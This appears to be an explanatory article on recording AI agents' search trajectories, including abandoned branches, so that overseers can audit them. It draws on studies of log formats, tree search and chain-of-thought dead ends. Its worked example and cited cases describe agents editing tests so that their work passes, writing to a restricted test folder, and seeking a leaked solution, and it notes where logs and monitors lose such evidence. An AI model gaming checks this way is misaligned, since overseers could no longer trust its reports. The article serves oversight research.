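# Logging the search trajectories of AI agents, including abandoned branches, for oversight

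## What an agent's search is, and what its final answer leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Logging an agent's search means recording everything it did to reach its result, including the approaches it gave up. The record is for an overseer, anyone who has to answer for what the agent does, such as a developer, an evaluator or an auditor. Most people who use agents see only the end product, such as a code change, a report or an answer. After a three-step task, there is little else to see. But as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, some runs take thousands of steps, and most of what happens in them never reaches the end product.

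### The loop and its record

At a workshop, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies tools, prompts and memory, and runs the loop. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model the task and the history so far. The model writes some reasoning (its chain of thought) and names an action, such as searching a folder or running a test. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model submits a result or the run hits a limit on steps, time or money.

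*Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of coding agents that fail after reaching the right code, represents such a run as a sequence of pairs (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ), where aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is what the agent observed afterwards. Here, trajectory has a somewhat broader meaning, covering the full sequence of states, reasoning, actions and results in one run, including any the agent later dropped. A transcript records the trajectory as text in time order, but it may leave parts out. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) worked with logs that held every tool call but no copies of the files between calls, so they had to replay the edits to recover the code at each step.

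An agent seldom knows at the start how to reach a result, so it searches. A branch is one of several different lines of attempts that start from the same state. When an agent backtracks, it returns to an earlier state or idea to try something else. It leaves behind an abandoned branch, which it stopped pursuing and which does not appear in its final output. A dead end is an abandoned branch that failed or could not continue. Many abandoned branches are not dead ends. For example, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a run in which the agent reached a state that solved its task, kept editing, and finished with the task unsolved.

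A branch can also be a whole run. *QLASS* (2025), which trains agents on trees of their own attempts, treats the task description as the root of the tree and each run of the task as a branch. On this view, an operator who runs an agent twenty times and keeps the best run has carried out a search, even if none of the twenty transcripts shows any branching.

### Search that a program runs

In explicit tree search, a program keeps several candidate states, scores them and expands the best. Koh, McAleer and colleagues built a clear early example for agents that use websites (*Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, 2024). Their program keeps a queue of page states, called the frontier, and works through it as follows.

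1. It takes the state with the highest priority out of the queue.
2. A model looks at the instruction and the screenshots so far and gives the state a value between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely it is that the agent has reached the goal.
3. If the value passes a threshold, or the program has already scored 20 states, the search stops and the agent goes to the best state found.
4. Otherwise, unless the branch is already five steps deep, the model proposes five next actions. The program executes each one and puts the resulting pages in the queue, under the score of the page they came from.
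5. The program returns to step 1. The next state in the queue may lie on a different branch, and going there is the backtrack.

With GPT-4o as the model and at most five actions per run, the search raised the success rate on a benchmark of 910 web tasks from 18.9% to 26.4%. Those scores are now out of date. Such a program is useful for oversight because it gives every abandoned branch its own entry, with a parent and a score, and a developer only has to save these entries to keep them.

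An agent can go back to an earlier step only if the state at that step can be restored. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that undoing previous steps "could be a strong assumption". Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open coding agents and found two ways to restore earlier states. DARS-Agent resets its sandbox and replays every action from the root to the branching point, so deeper branching points require more replaying. Moatless Tools holds file changes in memory and writes nothing to disk while it explores. A scaffold could also restore a state snapshot, which is a saved copy of the files, memory and context at one step. None of these methods can undo an external action such as sending an email.

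### Search inside one transcript

Only those two of Rombaut's 13 agents build a tree. Seven, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, use a plain sequential loop as their main structure. The model tries something, reads the error message, and tries something else in the same transcript. The program doesn't store a parent or a score for each attempt. The model can undo a failed edit, undo half of it, or build on top of it, so the files may not return to their earlier state.

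A reader has to infer the branches. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) does this with fixed text-matching rules that give each step one of 13 labels, such as a clean edit, a test run that fails, or an edit to a file the agent has already edited. Those three labels in a row suggest a failed patch followed by another attempt, but they could also come from an agent polishing a sound patch. A reader can therefore use the labels to find where a branch may have ended, but not to confirm that it did.

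The order of steps in a transcript is also an unreliable guide to the structure of the search. *CPNav* (2026), a robot navigation system, separates local backtracking, which returns to the parent of the current position, from global backtracking, which searches the whole history for any position with untried actions. After a global backtrack, adjacent lines in a transcript can belong to distant parts of the search.

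A run can also mix the two forms, and the record may not show it. In a case from *SWE-Trail* (2026), a method for collecting training runs, a coding agent proposed eight next actions at one checkpoint. One of them, running the relevant tests, led to a fix for a bug that five earlier runs had failed to solve. The exported record is one continuous trajectory, so anyone who received only that file would take it for a linear run.

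### Two agents, one patch

Goel and colleagues illustrate their method with a function, parse_date, that should return an empty value (None) when it receives an empty string but raises an error instead. A test checks for that value, and the correct fix adds two lines. Two hypothetical agents work on this bug. Agent A reads the function, adds the two lines, sees the test pass and submits. Agent B takes a longer route.

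| Step | What agent B does | Test result | Files that now differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patches the code that calls parse_date, so that it catches the error | Fails | The calling file |
| 2 | Undoes that patch and edits the test so that it expects the error | Passes | The test file |
| 3 | Restores the original test | Fails | None |
| 4 | Adds the two correct lines to parse_date | Passes | The file with parse_date |
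| 5 | Submits | Passes | The file with parse_date |

Step 1 is a dead end. The edit to the test is also an abandoned branch, but it passed the only check available. Neither appears in the submission, because a code change is the difference between the files at the start and the files at the end, which omits anything the agent wrote and then removed. Agents A and B submit the same two lines, so they are indistinguishable under outcome-only evaluation, which judges an agent solely by its final output.

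The example is invented but realistic. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to tests and expected outputs among the shortcuts in coding runs, and describes an agent that acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests but wrote into the test folder anyway. Actual patches are also nearly as clean as agent B's, so a reviewer will usually find no leftovers from which to reconstruct the search. Goel and colleagues traced every block of 6,728 successful patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python coding tasks, back to the step that wrote it. Of 3,987 blocks of code that the tests did not need, only 154 came from exploring or debugging steps. A language model labeled the steps and no human audited the labels, though a second model mostly agreed with them.

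Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tried to count how often a passing run resembles B more than A. They classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs by eight models as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent went in circles, retried blindly, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Their score partly penalises backtracking itself, which suits a measure of efficiency. An overseer should be slower to penalise it, since competent searchers give up wrong ideas.

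### What the dropped parts are good for

An overseer may want to know how many attempts the agent abandoned before it succeeded, what it was willing to try, what effects those attempts left behind, and why it dropped them.

Agents A and B differ most in what they are willing to do. B altered the test meant to check its work. This may have been innocent, because programmers sometimes change an expected value just to see whether a test runs at all. But if B is inclined to edit tests, that will matter on some later task where it does not restore the file. Failed attempts are also evidence of willingness. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 model tried and failed to find a solution that had leaked into a task's metadata. Grading the answer would not have revealed the attempt.

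Undoing an edit restores the file but does not reverse anything else the agent did. If agent B had upgraded a shared software library during step 1, or sent a test message to a real customer, that effect would remain, but the final patch would be the same two lines. The score of a failed run can also leave out such effects. In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, a coding agent that fails on a syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch (a saved line of work in a code repository, not a branch of the search) both score zero.

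The final answer also leaves out the agent's reasons. Agent B may have restored the test because it judged the edit illegitimate, or because it worked out that the edit would not help, since SWE-bench's grading resets test files before running them. Only the first reason would reassure an overseer, and only B's written reasoning could show which one applied, to the extent that it is honest. Reasons for rejecting an option can also point to faults in the option the agent kept. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chose to add a new conversion path to a Python library and leave the existing one alone, assuming that the new path would still respect developers' custom settings. A reviewing agent read the message explaining this choice, tested the assumption and found it false. The benefit across the whole study was modest. Reviewers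 found 25.87% of the known problems on average with the full trajectory, compared with 23.03% with only the patch and code. A more organised presentation raised the figure to 30.35%.

### The arithmetic of selection

The number of attempts matters for a reason that has nothing to do with the agent's character. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of a false success, a result that is wrong but passes the check. If an agent makes k independent attempts, the chance that none of them is a false success is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one is

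1 − 0.95^k.

This is 5% for one attempt, 23% for five, 40% for ten, and 64% for twenty. If an agent makes twenty attempts and none of them is any good, at least one will still pass more often than not, and the agent can report that one as a success. Twenty is a realistic number of attempts, since Agentless, one of the agents in Rombaut's study, generates 20 candidate patches by default. However, Agentless picks among them by majority vote, which the formula does not describe.

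The number of attempts helps an overseer judge whether the accepted result is sound because the odds of success differ between tasks. Suppose first that every attempt at every task has a 50% chance of a correct result and a 5% chance of a false success. One pass in eleven is then false, whether it comes on the first try or the ninth. Now suppose that only half of all tasks are like this, and that on the other half the agent can never be right but still has a 5% chance of a false success on each attempt. A pass on the first attempt is then false 17% of the time. If the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, it is false 68% of the time. On the twentieth, the chance is practically 100%, because by then the agent has almost certainly been working on a task it cannot do.

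Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in practice. They let models retry short programming problems until a solution passed a basic set of tests, then checked it against a stricter set. The share of false successes rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and the hard ones remained. When they weighted the harm of a false success at four times the benefit of a correct one, stopping after at most five attempts was best for all four models they examined. The models are old, and newer ones would fail less often on problems this simple, but the mechanism requires only an imperfect check and tasks that vary in difficulty.

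The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the odds of the next. Attempts by one agent rarely are, because they come from the same model and can share a misunderstanding. In the extreme case, where all twenty pass or fail the check together, the chance of a false success stays at 5%. An agent that reads the error messages between attempts may instead learn what passes the check, making each attempt more likely than the last to produce a false success. Without independence, twenty attempts with a 5% chance each can have an overall chance of false success anywhere from 5% to 100%. An overseer therefore needs the attempts themselves as well as their number, and in a linear run even the number depends on where someone decides one attempt ended and the next began.

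## How a log records branches

Agent B tried three ways to fix its bug, and the finished patch contains only the last. How easily an overseer can recover the other two depends on the log's format. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that most trajectories are stored in chronological logs, which keep the events but obscure how they depend on one another. Richer formats add timing, each entry's parent, or links between results, and each addition preserves different information about an abandoned branch.

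### A list of steps

The simplest log is a transcript in time order. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four things in each step: the model's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action actually taken, and the observation returned. A transcript with all four would include everything that agent B's patch omits, including the edit to the test and the agent's explanation of it.

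A transcript doesn't record the state of the files at the start of each step. Agent B adds its two correct lines just after it restores the test, but no line marks that the files are back in their original state. A reader can work this out for a run of ten steps, but Huo and colleagues note that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Viewing software helps only a little. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes the existing viewers for SWE-agent, an open coding agent, as mainly replaying single runs as formatted text.

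### Timed records inside one another

Tracing tools divide a run into spans. A span is a timed record of one operation and can contain other spans. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its agent platform, describes agent spans, generation spans (one model response each) and tool spans. In its worked example, a main agent hands parts of a task to two sub-agents. The trace of this 97-second turn contains 3 agent spans, 11 generation spans and 10 tool spans. The sub-agents ran at the same time, for 24 and 21 seconds. The trace shows this overlap and which agent made each call, whereas a flat transcript would have to interleave the sub-agents' steps.

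This nesting would help little with agent B, which works alone. The log would record B's failed patch and its correct one at the same level under the same agent, just as it would record two steps of a single plan.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software traces, has the same gap. Its conventions for AI standardize the names of spans and fields so that different tools can read each other's logs. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers calls to agents. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and still had the status "Development" in April 2026. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, lists nine types of operation under these conventions, including invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving data. None of them represents a fork, a retry or the end of a line of attempts. Developers can add custom fields, but other tools won't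 be able to interpret them.

Grouping spans can also fail. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* specifies that software should record a conversation identifier when one is readily available, but Honeycomb needs the identifier to group spans into a conversation. A sub-agent whose spans lack it could be missing from the grouped view even though its spans are in storage.

### Records with a parent

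To show branches, a log needs to record the state from which each attempt started. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records a related structure. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, every span has an identifier and a parent identifier, from which a function builds a tree. But the parent is the enclosing span, as in OpenAI's traces, rather than the starting state. Scout, a tool for searching agent transcripts, does record where a path forked. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* documents a record type for a "discarded alternative path", which holds the path's events and the identifier of the event where it forked. The format is still changing, and Meridian Labs (2026) has already moved Scout to Inspect's new branch scheme.

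Scout's record suits attempts that the software itself discards and reruns, because the software can record where it forked. Agent B changes course inside one conversation, so either the agent must record each branch's parent as it works or a reader must identify it afterwards. The table below lists the parents for agent B and adds two details to the story. In r1 the agent also upgrades a date library that other projects on the server share, and in r3 it notes an idea without trying it. The agent restores the project files to their original state, s0, before r2 and r4.

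| Identifier | Parent | Context seen by the model | Action | Result | State snapshot | Status | Reason for closing | Effects outside the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | None | Bug report | Reads parse_date and its test | Finds the cause of the error | s0 | Pursued | None | None |
| r1 | r0 | Bug report, r0 | Upgrades the library and patches the calling file | Test fails | s1 | Ruled out | The test calls parse_date directly | Library upgraded for other projects |
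| r2 | r0 | Bug report, r0, r1 | Edits the test to expect the error | Test passes | s2 | Ruled out | The grader will restore the test | None |
| r3 | r0 | Bug report, r0 to r2 | Notes that parse_date could return None for every invalid string | Not tried | None | Deferred | Still open | None |
| r4 | r0 | Bug report, r0 to r3 | Adds two lines to parse_date | Test passes | s4 | Pursued | None | None |
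| r5 | r4 | Bug report, r0 to r4 | Submits | Patch delivered | s4 | Pursued | None | None |

Each field answers a different question about the run.

| Field | Question | Answer for agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | How many approaches did the agent consider? | Four, of which it tried three |
| Parent | What did an attempt start from? | r4 started from the original files, not from the edited test |
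| Context | What did the model have in view when it chose? | Before r4, it had seen that editing the test produced a pass |
| Action | What was the agent willing to do? | Change the test that checks its work |
| Result | Did the attempt pass the check? | r2 did, and the agent dropped it anyway |
| State snapshot | Can someone inspect or restart the work at this point? | A reviewer can open s2 and read the altered test |
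| Status | Is this line of work finished? | r3 is still open |
| Reason for closing | Why did the agent stop? | It dropped r2 because the edit would not survive grading |
| Effects outside the run | What remains after the agent undoes its edits? | The upgraded library |

Parent and context are separate fields because undoing an edit restores the files but leaves the model's context unchanged. By r4 the files are back at s0, but the model's context still contains both earlier attempts.

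The parent field can also be misleading. The files in r4 start from s0, but the server still has the library upgrade from r1. The test that passed in r4 ran against the upgraded library and might fail on a machine with the old version. A snapshot should therefore include library versions as well as the project folder.

### Graphs of actions and results

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn transcripts into graphs called Graphectories. Each node is a distinct action, meaning a command with its arguments. A temporal edge leads from each action to the next. A structural edge links two actions when one acts on a place that contains the other's, such as a folder and a file inside it. When the agent repeats an action exactly, the temporal edge leads back to the existing node, which lists the outcome at each step. In one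 example, SWE-agent took 15 steps to fix a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Two of the steps repeated earlier actions, so the graph has 13 nodes and 14 temporal edges.

Agent B ran the same test after each of the three fixes it tried. In the graph, those runs would share one node, with the three outcomes listed in order, which makes it easy to see when an agent keeps returning to the same step. Across 4,000 runs, from two agents with four models each, the graphs of unsolved tasks were consistently larger than those of solved ones and had more edges leading back to earlier nodes. However, Liu and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the graph, because separate pieces of reasoning are hard to tell apart and including them would make the graph much bigger. The graph therefore doesn't show why an agent closed a branch.

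Their labels can also hide what matters to an overseer. An algorithm assigns each action to one of three phases: finding the bug, patching it, or validating the patch. It bases this on the command, whether the command touches a test file, and whether the agent has already patched anything. Any edit to a test file after the first patch counts as validation, so agent B is labeled as validating its work when it rewrites the test to expect the error. Its phases would run find, patch, validate, patch, validate, patch, validate, which fits the plan in SWE-agent's instructions because the plan allows an agent to revisit phases. The labels work for their purpose of studying how agents work through a problem, but someone looking for tampering would do better to search the nodes for edits to test files.

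AgentTrails links results rather than steps. It builds a provenance graph, which shows what each result came from. Tool calls and the items they produce are separate nodes, and the main rule for linking them is

eⱼ → aᵢ if K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ.args) ≠ ∅ and j < i.

Here eⱼ is an item that an earlier call produced, and K(eⱼ) is the set of names that identify it, such as a filename or web address. The set refs(cᵢ.args) contains the names in the arguments of a later call, aᵢ. If the two sets share a name, the program draws a link. It stores weaker matches, such as a value that appears in both places, only as candidate links. A language model can then propose corrections, which the program accepts if they are consistent with the order of events and the structure of the graph. Exact links, candidates and the model's edits remain distinguishable, so an auditor can discount the guesses.

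In such a graph, an abandoned branch tends to appear as a result that the main line of work never uses. When Wu and colleagues overlaid three runs of a gene-analysis task, the lower-scoring runs showed extra calls that branched away from the main path. The graph is less good at showing what an agent learned from a failure. Agent B may have learned from its failed patch to look at parse_date, but that lesson passed through the model's context, not through a file, so the exact rule finds no link. The rule as stated would also link the last test run to both Agent B's edited test and its restored test, because they have the same filename. A version number for each file would fix this. To measure accuracy, Wu and colleagues have marked 234 true links in ten runs by hand. They describe the early results as promising but don't give a figure.

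### Going back to an earlier web page

The program behind Koh and colleagues' web agent stores each state's parent as it searches, so no one has to add the parents afterwards. In one task, the agent had to put two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand on a shop's comparison list. Without search, it added the first item, returned to the homepage and got lost. Search let it leave an unpromising page and try another by repeating a cycle of three operations.

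1. **Expand.** To choose the five actions it will try from a page, the program asks the model for a next action 20 times and takes the most common answers.
2. **Score.** A page's score is the average of 20 judgments by a model. A judgment counts as 1 for success, 0.5 for a failure that is on the way to success, and 0 for any other failure. Ten judgments of 0.5 and ten of 0 give a score of 0.25.
3. **Return.** To reach a page on another branch, the program resets the site and repeats the actions that led to that page. Clicking the browser's back button could lose the scroll position or text already entered.

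A page gets a score of its own only when it reaches the front of the program's queue, because scoring every page immediately would require many more returns. A full search scores 20 pages, and each of the first 19 can open five more. Including the starting page, up to 96 pages can enter the search, and up to 76 of them never get a score. The log should mark these pages as deferred, since no model judged them. If it recorded only whether each page was chosen, the agent would appear to have considered and rejected all 76. For scored pages, the average alone doesn't explain why a score is low, so the developer also needs to save the 20 written judgments behind it.

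The program reached each of those pages by actually executing an action. This is harmless on a simulated shop, but on a live one, a reset can clear the agent's browser while leaving the order in the shop's database and the message in the recipient's inbox. Koh and colleagues give placing an order as an example of an action that is hard to undo. An agent could buy the wrong item, judge the branch a failure, return to the search page and buy the right one. Its final answer would mention only one purchase, but the customer would pay for both. The log should therefore list the first order as an outside effect even after the branch is closed, so that someone can cancel it.

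If the path to a page includes a purchase, replaying those actions to return to the page on a live site could place the order again. The program has to return to the page before each of the five actions it tries from there, so expanding one page could repeat the order several times.

Koh and colleagues suggest either a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive or a rule built into the scoring. Their program scores a page only after the agent has reached it, so a low score for the order confirmation page would come too late to stop the order. The rule has to give the checkout page a low score before the program tries any action from it.

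### Where a branch drops out

A scaffold may not record branches even when the log format has room for them. The most common problem arises in long runs. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds replace older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps transcripts on the user's computer, and Anthropic states that the original messages stay in the transcript when a user has it summarise part of a session. When someone resumes a compacted session, however, the model receives the summary, any messages that compaction left alone, and everything since. Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't reload the messages that the summary replaced. If the summary of agent B's run omitted the failed patch, the agent might try it again. A reader with the full transcript would see the repetition but would have to check the summary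 to explain it.

Tools for reading logs have to handle the same breaks. Scout joins the text across all compactions by default. It can also be set to read only the text after the last compaction, but this would leave out every earlier dead end.

Sub-agents can do a large share of the search, and their work may be logged outside the main record. In OpenAI's example, the two sub-agents used 124,511 of the session's 252,468 tokens and produced 5 of its 11 model responses. OpenAI records the sub-agents in the same trace as the main agent. Claude Code saves each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file under the session's folder, according to Mintlify's *session management*, an unofficial guide. An auditor who collects only the main file will see what a sub-agent reported back but not the attempts it abandoned.

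Scout scans each sub-agent separately but excludes "utility agents", such as a single-turn helper that checks shell commands. This keeps scans focused on the main work. But if a helper blocked a command and ended a branch, the scan would skip the helper's logged explanation.

Claude Code can also fork a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, the fork gets a copy of the conversation and a new identifier, and the original stays unchanged. Forking doesn't separate the branches' files, though, and Anthropic warns that a fork's edits are visible to any session working in the same directory. If two people resume one session in separate terminals without forking it, their messages mix in a single transcript. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, reports that each line holds its own identifier and that of the preceding message, which could help to separate the mixed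 messages. But Anthropic treats the format as internal and changes it between versions, so a script that relies on those fields may break with any release.

Claude Code takes a checkpoint of the files before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, rewinding can miss some file changes because the snapshots cover edits made with Claude's own editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands, and usually not edits by sub-agents. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The timing of checkpoints matters more for an agent that works alone. Agent B could complete its whole run after a single prompt, so there would be no checkpoint between r1 and r5, and a reviewer would have to reconstruct the altered test from the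 transcript.

Scaffolds also repeat model calls without the user seeing it. Inspect's record of a model call has a field for the number of times the scaffold retried the request. Most of these retries are caused by network faults or busy servers, not the agent's choices. But a scaffold that rejects an answer and asks the model for a new one is discarding a branch, and the retry count doesn't record what that branch contained. Monitoring can remove branches too. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that watches a run and blocks actions such as submitting an untested patch. It then reverts both the trajectory and the graph to the previous step, so the blocked attempt is lost unless the monitor keeps its own log.

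Finally, the logging software can have faults. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several recent repairs to Inspect. Until a release on 25 October 2026, a logged model input or output could change if the agent later edited the message. A release three days later stopped agent commands from bypassing transcript recording. An auditor therefore needs to know which software version produced a log, especially before treating an event's absence from the log as evidence that it didn't happen.

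### Recording what the model saw

Most of these gaps are easier to investigate if the log holds the exact text the model received at each step. TRACE, a framework described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026), records this text. It runs agents on Pi, an open-source scaffold, and adds an extension that the agent cannot see. Before every model call, the extension saves the complete context Pi has assembled and the request Pi sends to the model's provider. It also logs tool definitions and calls, changes to files in the workspace, and how each stored memory about the user was selected, worded and inserted.

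Hagar's experiment shows why the agent's context matters. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials with fixed search results. In some trials, the agent also had a short memory saying that the user preferred a particular publisher. That memory made the publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A log of only the searches and results would show that the agent chose some sources over others, but it would omit the memory that caused the choice.

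The same records would help with abandoned branches. A reader could compare the contexts before successive calls to find where a failed attempt was removed, and read the summary that replaced it. The reader would still have to work out where each branch began.

Full contexts take up a lot of space, because each one repeats most of the one before. Suppose that every step adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold never shortens the history. After 100 steps the transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the saved contexts add up to

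1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens,

about 50 times as much. A logger can avoid most of this by storing only what changed between calls and rebuilding each context when someone needs it. Access is harder to solve. TRACE works because the researcher controls the scaffold, whereas commercial products, as Hagar notes, often don't give users a complete view of the memory system that feeds the model.

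## Dead ends in a model's written reasoning

A model can also search within its chain of thought, proposing an approach, finding a problem and starting again before it calls a tool. Agent B's idea r3, making parse_date return None for every invalid string, never got past this stage, so no edit or test result records it. On a hard question, a chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Several groups have turned chains of thought into graphs, counted the dead ends and compared the counts with whether the answers were right. If the counts correlate with correctness, an overseer who can't check an answer could at least check how the model arrived at it.

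### From text to graph

Graphing a chain of thought requires cutting the text into steps, deciding which earlier step each one builds on, and marking the steps that belong to failed attempts. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, do all three with a single prompt. They give the full text to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ask for a diagram with one node for each distinct step. An arrow runs from one step to another only if the second uses information from the first. When the text turns to a new attempt, Claude has to attach it to the step where the attempts diverge rather than to the dead end just before it. Claude colors successful steps blue and failed attempts pink.

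The failed-step fraction (FSF) is the share of pink nodes:

FSF = failed nodes / all nodes.

The invented example below has ten steps. The task comes from the 24 Game, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once.

| Step | Text | Builds on | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 5 | None | No |
| 2 | 4 × 5 = 20, so 2 and 3 would have to make 4 | 1 | Yes |
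| 3 | 2 + 3 = 5, 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 − 2 = 1, so that fails | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | Alternatively, 2 × 12 = 24, so 3, 4 and 5 would have to make 12 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 × 4 = 12, but that leaves the 5 over | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Alternatively, 4 × 6 = 24, so 2, 3 and 5 would have to make 6 | 1 | No |
| 7 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 | No |
| 8 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 7 | No |
| 9 | Check: 4 × 6 = 24, and every number appears once | 8 | No |
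| 10 | Answer: 4 × (5 + 3 − 2) | 9 | No |

Four of the ten nodes are failed attempts, so the FSF is 4/10 = 0.4.

A failed step here is one that the model dropped, whether or not it was wrong. The first branch could not have worked, because no arithmetic with 20, 2 and 3 gives 24. The second could have, since 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 and 2 × 12 = 24, but both count as failed. But a chain that follows one mistaken idea all the way to a wrong answer has an FSF of zero.

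The result also depends on how finely the model divides the text. If it merged steps 2 and 3 into one node and steps 4 and 5 into another, the same text would score 2/8 = 0.25. Feng and colleagues report that all of Claude's graphs compiled without errors, but this checks only their syntax, not the division into nodes or the links between them.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, build a tree in several stages instead. A language model first writes a short sketch of the solution's main steps. A program splits the text at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the model matches each passage to a step in the sketch and labels the passage as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. A passage that goes deeper into the solution than the one before it becomes its child. A passage that returns to an earlier depth starts a new branch from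 the most recent node one level up. If the sketch for the example began with choosing a product that makes 24, steps 2, 4 and 6 would all return to that depth, and the tree would have three branches from the root.

### Dead ends and wrong answers

Feng and colleagues tested ten models on 300 US math competition questions from HARP and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Two were commercial models whose reasoning was accessible, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. The other eight were open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss families. The researchers compared the FSF with two simpler measures, length in characters and the review ratio. The review ratio is the share of the text that checks, restates or rewinds earlier work instead of moving the solution forward.

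A raw comparison would mislead, because hard questions produce both more dead ends and more errors. Suppose that a model gets 90% of easy questions right with an FSF of about 0.1, and 40% of hard questions right with an FSF of about 0.4. Across the whole set, chains with many dead ends will be wrong more often, even if dead ends make no difference on any single question. To avoid this, each model answered every question 16 times, and Feng and colleagues compared each answer with the others to the same question. They correlated

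Fᵢ − F̄ with Cᵢ − C̄,

where Fᵢ is the FSF of answer i and Cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. F̄ and C̄ are the averages over all answers to that question. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong dropped out, since they hold no information about the difference.

Among answers to the same question, those with a lower FSF were more often right, for all ten models and on both sets. Shorter answers and answers with less review also did better in most models, but less consistently. On math, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in answers with more review. The links on math were most consistent at the three hardest of the six difficulty levels. The position of the first failed step made little or no difference.

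Other studies control less tightly for difficulty. Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network to tell right answers from wrong ones by the shape of their trees. For each of five models and four datasets, they used 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, so guessing would be correct half the time. Classifying by length alone was correct for 67% to 72% of answers, depending on the model, and classifying by the trees was correct for 71% to 77%. The gain was largest on a broad knowledge test, where accuracy on one DeepSeek model's answers rose from 60% to 72%, and close to zero on some programming tasks. But the right and wrong answers could come from different questions, so the network may have partly learned to recognize hard questions.

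*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tests models on finding the best explanation for some evidence, such as a patient's diagnosis or the culprit in a mystery. A second model divided the reasoning of eight newer models into steps and labelled a step as backtracking if the reasoning model explicitly recognised an earlier error or contradiction and changed direction. Around the middle of the reasoning, backtracking was more common when the final answer was wrong. Salimi and colleagues give no figure for the difference and acknowledge that they haven't systematically evaluated the labelling model. They compared answers within each dataset but not within each question, so harder questions could explain some or all of the difference.

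Even among attempts at the same question, dead ends and wrong answers can have a common cause. If a model misreads the question early in its reasoning, the misreading may produce both. The dead ends would then be a useful warning of the failure but not its cause.

A high FSF seems to be a useful warning that an answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues collected 64 attempts from each model at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a math competition. For each problem, they picked the model's attempt with the lowest FSF, which raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. This method also helped every model on the science questions, and generally beat picking by length or review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which drew the graphs, was the weakest of the tested models at math and never saw the correct answers, so it probably wasn't just grading the attempts. The gain is better read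 as a second test of whether the FSF predicts correctness. Feng and colleagues treat it as causal evidence, but choosing among finished attempts doesn't change how the model produced them.

The warning may fail when a model was trained on the questions. When Feng and colleagues repeated the exercise on 180 more HARP questions, picking the answer with the least text or the least review reduced Qwen's accuracy to zero. They suspect that those questions were in Qwen's training data.

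### Removing the failed branches

Feng and colleagues tested whether dead ends themselves do harm by editing the models' written reasoning. They took 240 incorrect HARP answers, 80 from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and located the first and last failed branches in each. For each branch, they discarded everything after it and had the same model continue eight times from each of three versions, which kept the branch, removed it, or replaced it with a short summary. This produced 11,520 continuations. The table gives the share that reached the right answer.

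| Model | Failed branch | Kept | Removed | Replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. All three versions shared the same reasoning up to the branch, and the continuations had no length limit, so a lack of space doesn't explain the difference. The failed attempt seems to harm later reasoning even after the model abandons it.

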